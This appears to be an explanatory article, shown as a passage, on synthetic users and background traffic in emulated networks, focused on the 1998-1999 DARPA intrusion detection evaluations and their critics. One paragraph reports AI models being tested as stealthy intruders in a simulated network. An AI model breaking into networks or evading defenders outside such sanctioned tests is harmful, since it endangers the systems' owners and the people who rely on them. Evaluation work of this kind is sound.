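# Synthetic users and background traffic in emulated enterprise networks

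## Why does a test network need synthetic users?

An emulated network is a copy of a real network, made mostly of virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software but run real operating systems and programs. Security researchers use these copies to try out attacks and defences that no company would allow on the network its staff depend on. A cyber range is an emulated network used for training or for testing attacks and defences. An emulated network has no employees, so laboratories add synthetic users, which are programs that operate a computer as a person would or imitate the traces a person would leave. Background traffic is the harmless network activity that surrounds an attack. A traffic generator is software that produces background traffic, whether or not it models a user.

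### An office with nobody in it

*Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly on US defence problems, assembles an office network. One tool sets up the desktop machines, routers, firewalls, a Microsoft Exchange mail server, and Active Directory, the Microsoft service that stores user accounts and checks passwords. It also creates the accounts and mailboxes in bulk and installs browsers, mail programs and office software. Cyber ranges usually have no internet connection, so the Laboratory builds a small imitation of the internet. It makes shallow copies of tens of thousands of websites and deeper copies of some others, and runs its own DNS, the system that turns site names into addresses. Google does not release the software behind Gmail, so the Laboratory uses an open-source mail suite instead.

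A newly built test network has no users, so its mailboxes are empty and nobody logs in at nine, mistypes a password, forwards an attachment or saves a spreadsheet to the shared drive. Its Windows machines still authenticate to one another and run scheduled jobs, but most of the activity a security analyst would have to sort through on a working day is missing.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* is a public dataset covering 58 days of activity on the laboratory's internal network. It contains 1,648,275,307 events, or about 28 million a day, from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. Many events come from machine accounts and background services, so dividing the total by the number of users would overstate what one person does. Human activity is easier to distinguish in a later release from the same laboratory, which *Unified Host and Network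 Data Set* (Turcotte, Kent and Hash, 2017) describes. Its Windows logs include failed logins, screens locking and unlocking, and programs starting and ending, and its daily volume of network traffic rises and falls with the five-day working week.

### Alerts, and how many of them are real

An intrusion detection system is software that watches traffic or computers and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two strategies. In signature detection, someone writes rules in advance that describe bad behaviour. An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it, so it may catch attacks nobody has seen before.

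Two rates describe how well either kind of detector works. The detection rate is the share of malicious events that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. A looser rule or a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless activity. Axelsson's example is a clown detector that looks for large red noses, which finds all the clowns but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every setting gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from a detector that never alerts (both rates 0%) to one that alerts on everything (both rates 100%). Random guessing lies on the straight line between those two points, so a detector is only useful if its curve rises above that line.

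Analysts most want to know how likely an alert is to be real. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are malicious, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

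In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In this example, the share of alerts that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. With perfect detection, 10 of about 1,010 alerts would be real, still only 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth instead would make 9 of about 109 real, or 8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only about 9 false alarms per million harmless events.

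In the empty office, the same detector receives the 10 malicious events but none of the 999,990 harmless ones. It raises 9 alerts, all real. The detector has not improved, but there are now no harmless events for it to flag by mistake. A useless detector that flags every event would score even higher, with 10 alerts, all real. Nikolov (2020) writes in *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework* that without background noise, an attack is the only real activity on the network and is trivial to detect.

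Axelsson made the base-rate argument with a deliberately small installation of a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that never misses still produces alerts of which only two thirds are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, that share drops to about 2%. With a more believable detection rate of 70%, only 58% of alerts are real even at the lower false-alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events, and that several of the systems with published results were between ten and a thousand times worse.

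The argument depends on guesses about the number of intrusions, which Axelsson called subjective, and about how many false alarms a person will tolerate before ignoring the system. For the second guess, Axelsson had to rely on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that people lose trust in a system well before half its alarms are false. The model also fits badly when someone uses a stolen identity for weeks, because this affects far more than ten records and gives an anomaly detector more data to analyse.

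Later measurements suggest that the guesses were, if anything, optimistic. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from four years at a US supercomputing centre. Its analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack. The centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so an ordinary office might fare better. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, counted about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days at two customers of a commercial security centre. The centre's staff saw fewer alerts than that, because the count includes alerts from rules they had switched off as too noisy. The ROC curve's trade-off appeared there too, as rules meant to catch more by matching general traits of malicious behaviour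 made significantly more work for analysts.

The Los Alamos records allow a similar check on events instead of alerts, because they include a staged attack by a red team (security staff who play the intruder). The red team accounts for 749 of the 1.6 billion events, or about one in 2.2 million, according to G-Research's published file counts.

Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre as benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it should have but the activity had a legitimate reason, such as an old system that still needs an outdated version of Java. This complicates the arithmetic above, because a detector's false-alarm rate depends on the harmless activity around it. Braje notes that attackers often look like system administrators, who also scan ports, create accounts, change passwords and install software. A test network whose synthetic users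 only read the news and send email would produce plenty of events but very few that could be mistaken for an attack.

### Why not use real traffic?

Few companies will share recordings of their own network activity, which might otherwise make synthetic users unnecessary. According to Turcotte and colleagues, companies worry about security and their employees' privacy, and the data they do release has often lost too much detail to support much research. They also note that many companies never collect good enough data, and that nobody has much reason to make the effort. Adeleke (2020) adds that traffic can reveal proprietary information to competitors.

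Los Alamos was unusually generous in sharing its data, but it still replaced nearly all names of users, computers and programs with codes, kept the dates secret and removed anything that would link its machines to the outside world. Its network records are flow records, which list the machines that communicated, how long they did so and how many bytes they exchanged. They leave out the contents of the traffic, which most commercial intrusion detection systems inspect.

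Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, point out that a working network would make a poor laboratory even without the privacy problem. It may suffer too few successful attacks to test anything with, and its owners will not let researchers stage dangerous ones. Because there is only one copy of the network and it changes all the time, researchers cannot repeat an experiment with just one setting altered. Recorded logs are also not enough for tests with a live intruder, who needs a running network to break into.

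Synthetic activity avoids most of these problems. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues explain in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that Lincoln Laboratory imitated the traffic of an Air Force base for its 1998 and 1999 tests of intrusion detectors partly so that it could share the results with other researchers without security or privacy concerns. They also wanted to measure false alarms, which a comparison of ten commercial products at the time had not done. They judged that a system that raises more than hundreds of false alarms a day costs too much to run, however many attacks it catches.

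### Three ways to supply the activity

The simplest method is to replay recorded packets (the small units in which data crosses a network). A sensor on the network then picks up real conversations, with whatever contents the recording kept. But almost nothing happens on the computers themselves. No one logs in, no browser starts and no file changes, so each machine's logs stay as sparse as before. Replay also needs a recording, which brings back the privacy problem. The recorded conversations also continue unchanged even if an intruder has shut down the server they involve.

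A laboratory can instead generate packets from statistics, so no one's real email has to be shared. Harpoon, which Sommers and Barford introduced in *Self-Configuring Network Traffic Generation*, produces streams of packets whose sizes, timing and spread across addresses match those of measured traffic. Commercial generators such as BreakingPoint go further and imitate particular protocols. Braje writes that replay and protocol imitation both scale very well and are good enough for many purposes, such as pushing as many bits as possible through a link. The network records can then resemble those of a busy office in volume and timing, but matching a flow's statistics does not guarantee that its contents are realistic. The computers also remain as idle as they are under replay. Much published work uses even simpler traffic. Adeleke surveyed over 7,000 networking papers and found that most used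 only generators that send at a constant or maximum rate.

The most laborious method is to drive real applications. A program controls the browser, mail client and word processor on each machine, and their use generates the traffic. For example, visiting a web page triggers a lookup of the site's address without anyone having to program it. Lincoln Laboratory's LARIAT and Carnegie Mellon University's GHOSTS both work this way. In the GHOSTS set-up that Nikolov describes, a client program on each computer follows a timeline of tasks for certain hours. One sample entry runs a network status command, waits fifteen minutes and starts again.

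Synthetic users also fill the records on the computers. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes similar simulated activity, which leaves file changes, program starts and stops, network flows and login traces, some of which overlap with the traces of an attack. A synthetic user with a real browser can also click on a malicious link, giving an intruder a kind of opening that is common in real offices but absent from a network without users.

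According to Braje, synthetic users make test networks more complex and limit their size, because each user needs its own complete operating system. The controlling software can also reveal that the network is a test. A GHOSTS client, for example, is a program that reports to a central server, and no ordinary office computer runs one. This is a simulation artifact, a feature of the data that comes from how the test was built and would not appear in a real network. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022) describes test machines fitted with extra network cards to keep control and measurement traffic out of the stream the detectors monitored. This keeps the network records clean, but it would not hide a controlling program from software on the same computer.

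Whether a method is good enough depends on what the detector examines. Uetz and colleagues give timing as an example. Most intrusion detection systems look only at the contents of packets, so data with realistic contents but unrealistic timing is valid for testing them, though not for testing a system that takes timing into account. Similarly, replay may be adequate for testing a network sensor but useless for testing endpoint protection, the security software on each computer that blocks or reports suspicious programs.

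### What laboratories use it for

Testing detectors is the oldest use of synthetic users, and anomaly detectors require the most from them. Most of the tools in the 2022 evaluation needed several weeks of activity to learn what was normal before the test could begin. Any machine the team added had to behave like the rest, including in its logins and logouts, or the tools might have flagged it for being new.

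Training defenders requires synthetic users who respond to events in the exercise. *ACTING* (2026), a design for linking cyber ranges together, has blue users who react to events such as phishing emails, red users who attack, and grey users who browse and create files. A trainer can change their behaviour during an exercise. *Realistic simulation of users for IT systems in cyber ranges* (2021) lists loss of immersion as the first consequence of missing user activity. It also warns that detectors may be trained on biased data and that attackers may no longer find decoy networks credible.

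Researchers who make datasets also want to reproduce the same user activity exactly. Uetz and colleagues recommend generating random behaviour from a fixed seed, so that the activity varies during a run but is identical each time the run is repeated. In *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*, synthetic users follow schedules of email, internal websites and remote desktops. A synthetic administrator also occasionally connects to machines and runs commands, which provides some of the harmless activity that most resembles an attack.

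Despite these uses, only about 8% of cyber ranges in a survey cited by *PHASE* (2025) made realistic traffic a priority.

The newest use of synthetic users is in testing AI models as intruders. One example is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute on two models that broke into the institute's hardest simulated network. An empty network can show whether a model gets in, but not how stealthy it is, because stealth is how well an intruder can reach its goal unnoticed by defenders who also have harmless activity to deal with.

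## How did Lincoln Laboratory make the background traffic for the 1998 and 1999 datasets?

In the 1990s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research funding agency, sponsored yearly speech recognition evaluations in which research groups worked from shared recordings. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, credit these evaluations with a substantial part of the field's rapid progress, because they drew researchers to the hard problems and made it easier for newcomers to join. DARPA wanted a similar evaluation for intrusion detection, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory built it under an Air Force contract.

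Lippmann and colleagues list only two earlier studies that had measured false alarms. One tested two systems and the other tested three, each with four types of attack. Their harmless traffic was a small number of scripted sessions of telnet (a program for running commands on a distant computer) or FTP (a way of copying files between machines). The new programme was much more ambitious. Lippmann, Cunningham and colleagues (1999), in *Results of the DARPA 1998 Offline Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, wanted detectors to catch more attacks while cutting false alarms to between a hundredth and a thousandth of their number at the time.

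### Why not record a real base?

Lincoln Laboratory first considered recording traffic at a working Air Force base and attacking parts of its network under controlled conditions. It dropped the idea because of privacy concerns and the risk to the network.

The laboratory's second idea was to clean the recordings and mix attacks in afterwards. Someone would have had to examine every email, file transfer and web session, and change every user name, network address, file name and machine name. Lippmann and colleagues also expected that adding attacks to cleaned traffic would leave artifacts.

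Lincoln Laboratory measured real traffic and generated similar traffic on a private network, using real machines and much of the network software that bases used. Lippmann and colleagues drew the measurements from four months of data from Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts and more than 50 other bases. A year later, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) described the traffic more narrowly in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, as roughly similar to what they had measured on one base in early 1998, and listed ten similarities.

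Three of the ten concern the total number of connections a day, the number for each of the main network services, and the average traffic in each 15-minute interval of the day. Four concern which websites people visited, what they used telnet for, how often they typed each command, and how often they mistyped their passwords. Two more reproduce details of how the network operated. Machines fetched the exact time from remote computers, and one database opened automatically for anyone who logged in to its server by telnet.

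The last item affects false alarms most directly. The Air Force's own intrusion detection system, ASIM, searched traffic for suspicious keywords. The Laboratory made those keywords appear in mail, telnet sessions and transferred files about as often as they did in real traffic, so that the false alarm rate would be similar to ASIM's in actual use. This is a sensible way to calibrate a test of keyword detectors, but not of detectors that examine something else.

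### A few machines posing as thousands

The test bed represented a fictional Eyrie Air Force Base on one side of a router and the internet on the other. In 1998, the usual targets of attacks were three real machines on the base, which ran Linux, SunOS and Solaris, all varieties of UNIX. A fourth machine, the inside gateway, simulated hundreds of office PCs and workstations. On the outside, one gateway simulated hundreds of workstations and another simulated thousands of web servers.

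The gateways could do this because the Air Force Research Laboratory had modified the core of their operating system so that one computer could use many network addresses. To any device monitoring the network, a gateway's packets appeared to come from whichever machine it was imitating at the time. Real operating systems handled the packets, so Lippmann and colleagues did not have to simulate the low-level exchanges that open and close a connection.

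In 1998 the program tcpdump recorded every packet at a single point just outside the base. The Laboratory also collected audit records from the Solaris machine, which log the requests that programs make to the operating system, and copied the victims' disks every night. It launched all of that year's attacks from outside, so each one left evidence at the recording point. The network had no firewall, because the evaluation tested the detection of attacks and a firewall would have blocked some of them.

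### A synthetic programmer's day

The Laboratory wrote programs called user automata to simulate hundreds of secretaries, programmers, managers and other workers. Each type of worker had a statistical profile that set how often the user gave each command, when sessions usually began, how long they lasted and which machines they connected. A modified version of expect, a scripting language for operating interactive programs, generated the keystrokes and imitated the rhythm of human typing.

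A script simulated a programmer at Eyrie who worked remotely. On a weekday, some time after the test bed started at eight, the script opened a telnet connection from one of the imaginary outside workstations to a machine on the base and entered a name and password, occasionally getting the password wrong. It then moved between directories, edited a C program taken from public-domain software, compiled and ran it, looked something up in the UNIX manual and sent some mail. The order and mix of these actions varied between sessions because the script made each choice at random according to the profile. Lippmann and colleagues show such telnet sessions staying open for two to six hours.

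Activity was heaviest in the middle of the day and declined after 6 p.m. The test bed ran until about 6 a.m., and staff then had two hours to collect the recordings, load the next day's traffic files and reboot every machine. By then the network recording contained the packets from the programmer's session, and if the session had been on the Solaris machine, there were audit records of it too.

Simulated secretaries edited documents and sent mail, while many other simulated users mostly sent mail and browsed. By 1999, scripts also simulated people who logged in only to read their mail and people who used the database.

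To create some of the users' email, the Laboratory took about 10,000 real messages to and from computer professionals and removed names and other private details with a 40,000-word dictionary. It then counted the words and two-word sequences and generated new messages with the same frequencies. The resulting text has plausible neighbouring words but no sustained meaning, which is enough for a detector that counts keywords. Other messages were real ones from public mailing lists. For the web, a program visited thousands of sites popular with university and government staff, the more popular ones more often, and saved their content. The outside gateway then served those copies in place of the real internet.

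Lippmann and colleagues describe the timing of web browsing in the 1999 version precisely enough to write down. Sessions began according to a Poisson process, in which each start is independent of the others, with a rate *λ*(*t*) that changed over the day:

average number of sessions starting between times *a* and *b* = ∫ₐᵇ *λ*(*t*) d*t*

If the rate at eleven in the morning were 120 sessions an hour, for example, an average of 30 would start in a quarter of an hour, and the actual number would usually fall within five or six of that. A session covered between 1 and 50 pages. The gaps between a user's actions followed an exponential distribution, so with an average gap of *m*:

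probability that a gap is longer than *t* = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the gaps between clicks averaged 30 seconds, about 37% would last longer than 30 seconds and 5% longer than 90. Under this distribution, a user is equally likely to click in the next second however long they have already waited.

People did some work by hand because it was too complex to script. They upgraded software, added users, changed passwords and remotely ran programs with graphical interfaces. Much of this was system administration, the attack-like activity that Braje described, and the Laboratory could not generate it in bulk.

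### How the attacks went in

The Laboratory sorted its attacks into four classes. A probe scans a network for machines and weaknesses. A denial-of-service attack crashes or overloads a machine. In a remote-to-local attack, someone without an account gains access to a machine, and in a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account gains full control of it.

Preparing one attack took between a week and a month. Staff got it working on the test bed, automated it, sometimes built a stealthier version, and wrote a procedure to confirm that it had succeeded. They based some scenarios on transcripts of real intrusions into Air Force systems. They also added harmless traffic to match the attacks. For example, when an attack used X Windows, a system for displaying programs on a remote screen, they had ordinary users generate X Windows traffic too. Otherwise, a detector could have caught the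 attack just by noticing that the service was in use.

The Laboratory labeled the data with a list for each day, which had a line for every relevant connection or packet. Each line gave the start time, duration, service, addresses, a score and a name. Lines for attack traffic had a score of 1 and the attack's name, and the rest had a score of 0 and a dash in place of the name.

The list for 3 July 1998 has more than 287,000 lines. Lippmann and colleagues count 4,341 web connections, 3,584 mail connections, 335 telnet connections and eight attacks that day. At 11:12, an 86-second telnet session carried a user-to-root attack on one of the base's machines. Its outside address had taken part in an ordinary file transfer at 8:01 that morning, so the address alone would not have exposed the attacker. Other attacks were far more conspicuous. One flood in the early evening accounts for most of the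 day's 527,848 packets of a single type, which the list abbreviates.

Software did part of the labelling, but staff had to correct much of it by hand. In 1999 the Laboratory therefore launched most attacks from one dedicated machine and recorded that machine's traffic separately. Its software changed the network's routing whenever the attacker was supposed to have a new address. Staff also built the user-to-root attacks into the telnet script so an attack could occur in the middle of an otherwise normal session.

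### The 1998 evaluation

Six research groups took part, tuning their systems on seven weeks of labelled training data they received between July and September 1998. In late October they received two weeks of unlabelled test data, processed it at their own sites and sent back a score for each connection they thought was part of an attack. The full dataset has more than 300 attacks of 38 types, with 120 of them in the test data.

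The best system for each class of attack, working mainly from network recordings, performed as follows:

- It caught almost 97% of the 17 probes, with about eight false alarms a day.
- It caught 65% of the 43 denial-of-service attacks, with very few false alarms.
- It caught between 60% and 70% of the 38 user-to-root attacks, with fewer than four false alarms a day.
- It caught under 35% of the 22 remote-to-local attacks.

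For comparison, the Laboratory ran a simple system that counted 30 suspicious keywords, like many products of the time. It found fewer than 30% of the user-to-root attacks even when it raised 500 false alarms a day. There were few attacks, and Lippmann and colleagues put the margin of error for each attack class at 12 to 18 percentage points, so only large differences between systems are meaningful.

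Detectors did better with audit records than with network traffic on user-to-root attacks against the Solaris machine. Two rule-based systems caught 77% and 91% of these attacks with less than one false alarm a day. An anomaly detector that had learned normal sequences of audit records caught all 22, but with slightly more than ten false alarms a day.

The best single system caught about 75% of the 120 attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. The test data was unusually full of attacks, which makes this result look better beside the arithmetic in Axelsson's base-rate argument. Over ten days, it held 120 attacks and 660,049 normal sessions, or 12 attacks a day. If each detected attack raised one alert, the system would have raised about nine real alerts a day and at most two false ones, so more than 80% of its alerts would have been real. With one attack a day and the same detection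 and false-alarm rates, that share could fall to about 27%.

The groups' systems did much worse on attacks that were missing from the training data. At ten false alarms a day, the top two systems in each class caught on average between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, but fewer than 25% of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks. Novelty explains much of the poor result for remote-to-local attacks, since Lippmann and colleagues count 17 of the 22 as new. The three leading systems missed all four attacks that the Laboratory had invented for the evaluation. The systems caught new probes and new user-to-root attacks more often than the other new attacks because they left traces similar to those of the old ones.

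### What changed in 1999

The second evaluation focused on new attacks. The Laboratory included examples of only a few of them in the training data, and it analysed why each system missed attacks. It also added a victim machine running Windows NT, which the military was increasingly using, and a second recording point, inside the base, so that it could include attacks that started there. A fifth class, data attacks, covered the theft of files that the base's security policy did not allow to be moved.

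Several changes came from the participants. To help anomaly detectors, two of the three training weeks had no attacks, and the third had a few. Scoring also became simpler, because groups only had to give the time and the victim's address for each alert instead of matching alerts to individual connections. An alert counted as correct if it gave the victim's address and a time during the attack or within 60 seconds of it.

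Eight sites entered 18 systems. Over the three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, the Laboratory launched more than 200 instances of 58 attack types. The harmless traffic between the base and the outside averaged 411 megabytes a day, most of it between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was low compared with large commercial and academic networks in 2000, but it matched what they had measured on the Air Force base and kept the files small enough to download.

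The table gives the best system's detection rate for each class of attack and each victim at ten or fewer false alarms a day, with the number of attacks in brackets.

| Attack class | Solaris | Windows NT | SunOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 63% (19) | 69% (16) | 88% (8) | 84% (19) |
| Probe | 60% (5) | 80% (5) | 60% (5) | 60% (8) |
| Remote to local | 50% (12) | 40% or less (12) | 67% (3) | 64% (25) |
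| User to root | 100% (11) | 40% or less (13) | 40% or less (3) | 40% or less (10) |
| Data | 100% (6) | 40% or less (5) | no attacks | 40% or less (4) |

Another 11 probes swept the whole network, and the best system detected 46% of them. These percentages are generous because the Laboratory scored each system only on the attacks it was designed to detect. Even so, the two systems with the widest coverage detected only about half of the attacks they were scored on, 85 of 169 and 81 of 173.

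Solaris was the only UNIX victim that kept detailed audit records. Windows NT kept records too, but the participants had little experience with them. The Laboratory later found that rules written for the specific attacks could have detected all but two of the Windows NT attack types from those records.

The systems were still weakest against new attacks. The best system in each class caught an average of 72% of old attacks carried out openly but only 19% of new ones. All 18 systems missed every instance of ten of the 58 attack types. In some cases a system did not monitor the protocol the attack used, or did not examine it closely enough. In others its rules were too specific to an older version of the attack.

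In 1998 the systems caught stealthy probes and user-to-root attacks about as often as open ones. In 1999 network-based systems did much worse on the stealthy versions, although systems that read the Solaris audit records still caught the user-to-root attacks accurately. Between the two evaluations, the Laboratory had redesigned its UNIX user-to-root attacks to be hard for the network-based systems it had tested in 1998 to detect. Stealth in these results therefore depends on the type of detector as well as the attack, since an attack that was nearly undetectable in network traffic could be easy to detect in the target machine's audit records.

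### What Lincoln Laboratory claimed about realism

The Laboratory's descriptions of the test network became more cautious over time. In their 1999 slides, Lippmann and colleagues said that it simulated a typical Air Force base. A year later, they wrote that its flat layout, with no firewalls or internal divisions, was "not representative of an Air Force base". They called it a minimal network that supported the participating detectors, the attacks of interest and most types of traffic seen across many bases.

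Lippmann and colleagues were most careful about false alarms. Almost all of the 1999 systems reached their best detection rate at ten or fewer false alarms a day, and most stayed well below ten. The researchers warned readers not to misinterpret these low numbers, which they attributed to light traffic whose mix of services hardly changed and to the three weeks that participants had to tune their systems on the same kind of traffic. In their view, the data could show which of two detectors raised fewer false alarms on the same background traffic, but finding out how many either would raise at a real site required testing it on that site's traffic. They planned to do this with a few of the best systems.

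Lippmann and colleagues had more confidence in their results about missed attacks. They argued that these results were relatively independent of the details of the evaluation, because they depended on the traces each attack left and on how each detector worked. That is true for a system that never analyzed the relevant protocol, since it would miss the attack against any background traffic. The argument is less convincing for slow probes, which some systems missed because they raised alerts only for probes above a certain speed. Lowering that threshold would have caught more probes but also caused more false alarms, and the number of additional false alarms depends on the background traffic.

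By the time the 1999 results came out, more than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 data. They used it to develop research and commercial detectors and to train security analysts. A processed part of the data became the KDD Cup 99 dataset for a data-mining contest. Critics soon questioned how closely the traffic resembled that of a real network. The Laboratory had found the test bed laborious to run, and later built LARIAT, a more automated successor.

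## What did critics find wrong with the 1998 and 1999 data?

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), a long critique of the 1998 and 1999 evaluations, appeared a month after Lincoln Laboratory presented its analysis of the second. McHugh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, relied almost entirely on what the Laboratory had published. He argued that an experiment likely to influence the field for years should be documented publicly in enough detail for others to repeat it. Most of the critique concerns the 1998 evaluation and its network recordings.

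His objections were not obvious to most researchers when the Laboratory's study came out, though they can seem so now. In *Homework #6*, a reading assignment, Paxson cautions students at Berkeley that the vast majority of researchers saw no particular shortcomings in the study at the time.

### False alarms with no known meaning

False alarms come from harmless traffic, so anyone who generates that traffic artificially has to show that detectors raise about as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. McHugh found no sign that the Laboratory had shown this, by analysis or experiment. He considered this failure crucial and thought the false-alarm results deserved little weight until someone corrected it.

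Lippmann and colleagues listed ten similarities between the 1999 traffic and real traffic, but the list is only a partial answer to the criticism. The Laboratory matched suspicious keywords with false alarms in mind, but nothing shows that the other similarities involve features that cause false alarms. McHugh conceded that nobody yet understood the causes of false alarms well enough to calibrate a dataset properly. Even without that understanding, the Laboratory could have run a pilot study that compared how many false alarms a few detectors raised on real and synthetic traffic.

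McHugh also suspected that the traffic was too clean. Earlier measurements, including some by Paxson, had found a surprising amount of junk traffic, or "crud", on the internet. Some machines send storms of packets that close or reset connections. Some packets arrive in fragments despite carrying a flag that forbids splitting them, and some data changes when it is resent. Badly written network software on PCs can cause floods that look just like a denial-of-service attack. A detector should flag much of this as suspicious, so leaving it out removes a likely source of false alarms. The Laboratory never mentioned adding crud in its descriptions of the data.

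The data also seemed to lack harmless scans. Many real sites set their detectors to ignore short scans because they are so common and few lead to anything worse. The evaluation could count a short scan as an attack, so it rewarded detectors for a level of sensitivity that would have overwhelmed an analyst at a real site with alerts.

### How busy was the base?

McHugh measured four days of the 1998 training data and found average rates of 8.8, 9.9, 34.0 and 51.4 kilobits a second. The fictional Eyrie base was supposed to have hundreds of workstations. At Portland State University, a building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits a second, and the engineering school, with about 1,000 workstations and servers, averaged about 10,000. The 1999 traffic was in the same range as the 1998 traffic, at 411 megabytes in a 22-hour day, or about 42 kilobits a second.

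Lippmann and colleagues said that this volume matched what they had measured on a real base. McHugh's figures do not refute this, because a university engineering school may use its network more than a base does. The volume still matters because the Laboratory reported false alarms per day. The best single system in 1998 raised fewer than two a day on about 66,000 normal sessions. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, the same system could raise up to 200 a day on a network a hundred times busier. The Laboratory's limit for an operator was 100 alerts a day.

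Heavy traffic can also make a detector miss attacks. *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mell, Hu and colleagues, 2003), a joint report by the US standards institute NIST and Lincoln Laboratory, describes a magazine's test of five commercial products. With no background traffic, the products detected between 78% and 93% of 27 attacks. At 90 megabits a second, one product detected 15% and the others between 63% and 78%. Participants in the DARPA evaluations did not face this problem because they worked through recordings at their own pace, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well the same systems would cope with a busy live network.

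### What the attacker wants and what the detector sees

The Laboratory's four main classes sort attacks by the attacker's aim. McHugh objected that this is of little use to someone designing a detector. Denial-of-service attacks, for example, can hit packet-handling software, a mail or web server, or the operating system's table of running programs. These attacks have almost nothing in common that a detector watching the network or the machine could observe. He suggested grouping attacks by the layer of network software they exploit, which would show what a detector has to examine to notice them.

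He said different classes might have changed the rankings, but admitted that this was speculation. The Laboratory's 1999 results do support the general point, because detectors' success against one class, user-to-root attacks, depended heavily on whether they had the Solaris machine's audit records to examine.

The mix of attacks was also unlike what real sites reported. The 1998 data has 114 user-to-root attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks, 64 probes and 34 remote-to-local attacks, whereas real sites reported probes far more often than anything else. This undermines any overall score, such as the 75% of attacks that the best single system caught, because the score depends on the mix. It affects the separate scores for each class much less. According to McHugh, the Laboratory played down the overall score, but DARPA wanted a single number for comparing systems.

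Apart from probes, the attacks also hit only a handful of machines. A participant could have cut false alarms by configuring a detector to ignore all the other machines, and the 1998 rules did not forbid this. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so, and no evidence suggests that anyone did.

### A tenth of a percent of what?

DARPA wanted detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but had not specified the denominator. Detectors differ in their "unit of analysis". Some make a decision about each packet, and others wait for a whole connection. McHugh argued that the right denominator is the number of decisions the detector makes on harmless data, which can only be obtained from the detector. In the 1998 test data, 0.1% of normal sessions is 66 false alarms a day, but 0.1% of packets would be 1,320 if a session averaged 20 packets.

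In 1998 the Laboratory used sessions as the denominator for every system's false-alarm rate, which suited some systems better than others. In 1999 it stopped using sessions and gave no denominator. It used a variation on the ROC curve that plotted the share of attacks detected against false alarms per day instead of the false-alarm rate.

McHugh traced the use of false alarms per day to word spotting, the branch of speech recognition in which the Laboratory's group had worked. A founder of Verbex, a speech recognition company of the 1970s, told him that its military customer thought a listener could cope with only so many alarms an hour. The measure was therefore based on the listener's capacity rather than on the speech. It also depends on the speed of the data as well as the quality of the detector, so someone could produce any number of false alarms per day from the same recording by changing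 the times on the packets.

Mell and colleagues, three of whom worked at Lincoln Laboratory, defended the practice. They argued that the right unit depends on how a detector works internally, which testers often cannot find out for a commercial product. They agreed that the result is not a true ROC curve but thought it more useful for an evaluation. An analyst needs to know how many alerts will arrive in a day, but can apply that number to another network only by knowing how much traffic produced it. McHugh's minimum demand, that the Laboratory print the data rate on each graph, would have been easy to meet.

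He had a similar complaint about the Laboratory's baseline, a simple keyword counter that it presented as typical of commercial products. The systems it cited as examples were considerably more sophisticated, and the Laboratory had not tested any commercial products itself. Mell and colleagues report that Anzen Computing replayed the Laboratory's recordings to five commercial detectors. The best caught only about half of the 43 attacks, but this poor result does not show that the detectors were as crude as the baseline.

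McHugh did not dispute one of the main findings, that the systems were very bad at detecting new attacks. An anonymous reviewer had pointed out to him that this finding hardly depends on the background traffic. McHugh replied that the Laboratory could therefore have discovered it with much less work.

### A comparison with a real server

McHugh had shown that the Laboratory lacked evidence that its traffic was realistic, but not that the traffic was unrealistic. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) made the missing comparison with real traffic. They did so because their own anomaly detectors had been catching some of the 1999 attacks for reasons that made no sense.

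Mahoney and Chan recorded traffic at the main server of the computer science department at the Florida Institute of Technology, which hosted several thousand web pages and some staff accounts. The recordings contain 100 million packets from weekdays over ten weeks in late 2002. They compared this traffic with the two attack-free weeks of the 1999 data, mainly by counting how many different values each feature of the incoming traffic took. An anomaly detector raises an alert on an unfamiliar value, so a feature that keeps taking new values will cause repeated false alarms.

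| Feature of incoming traffic | Simulated (1999) | Real (2002) |
|---|---|---|
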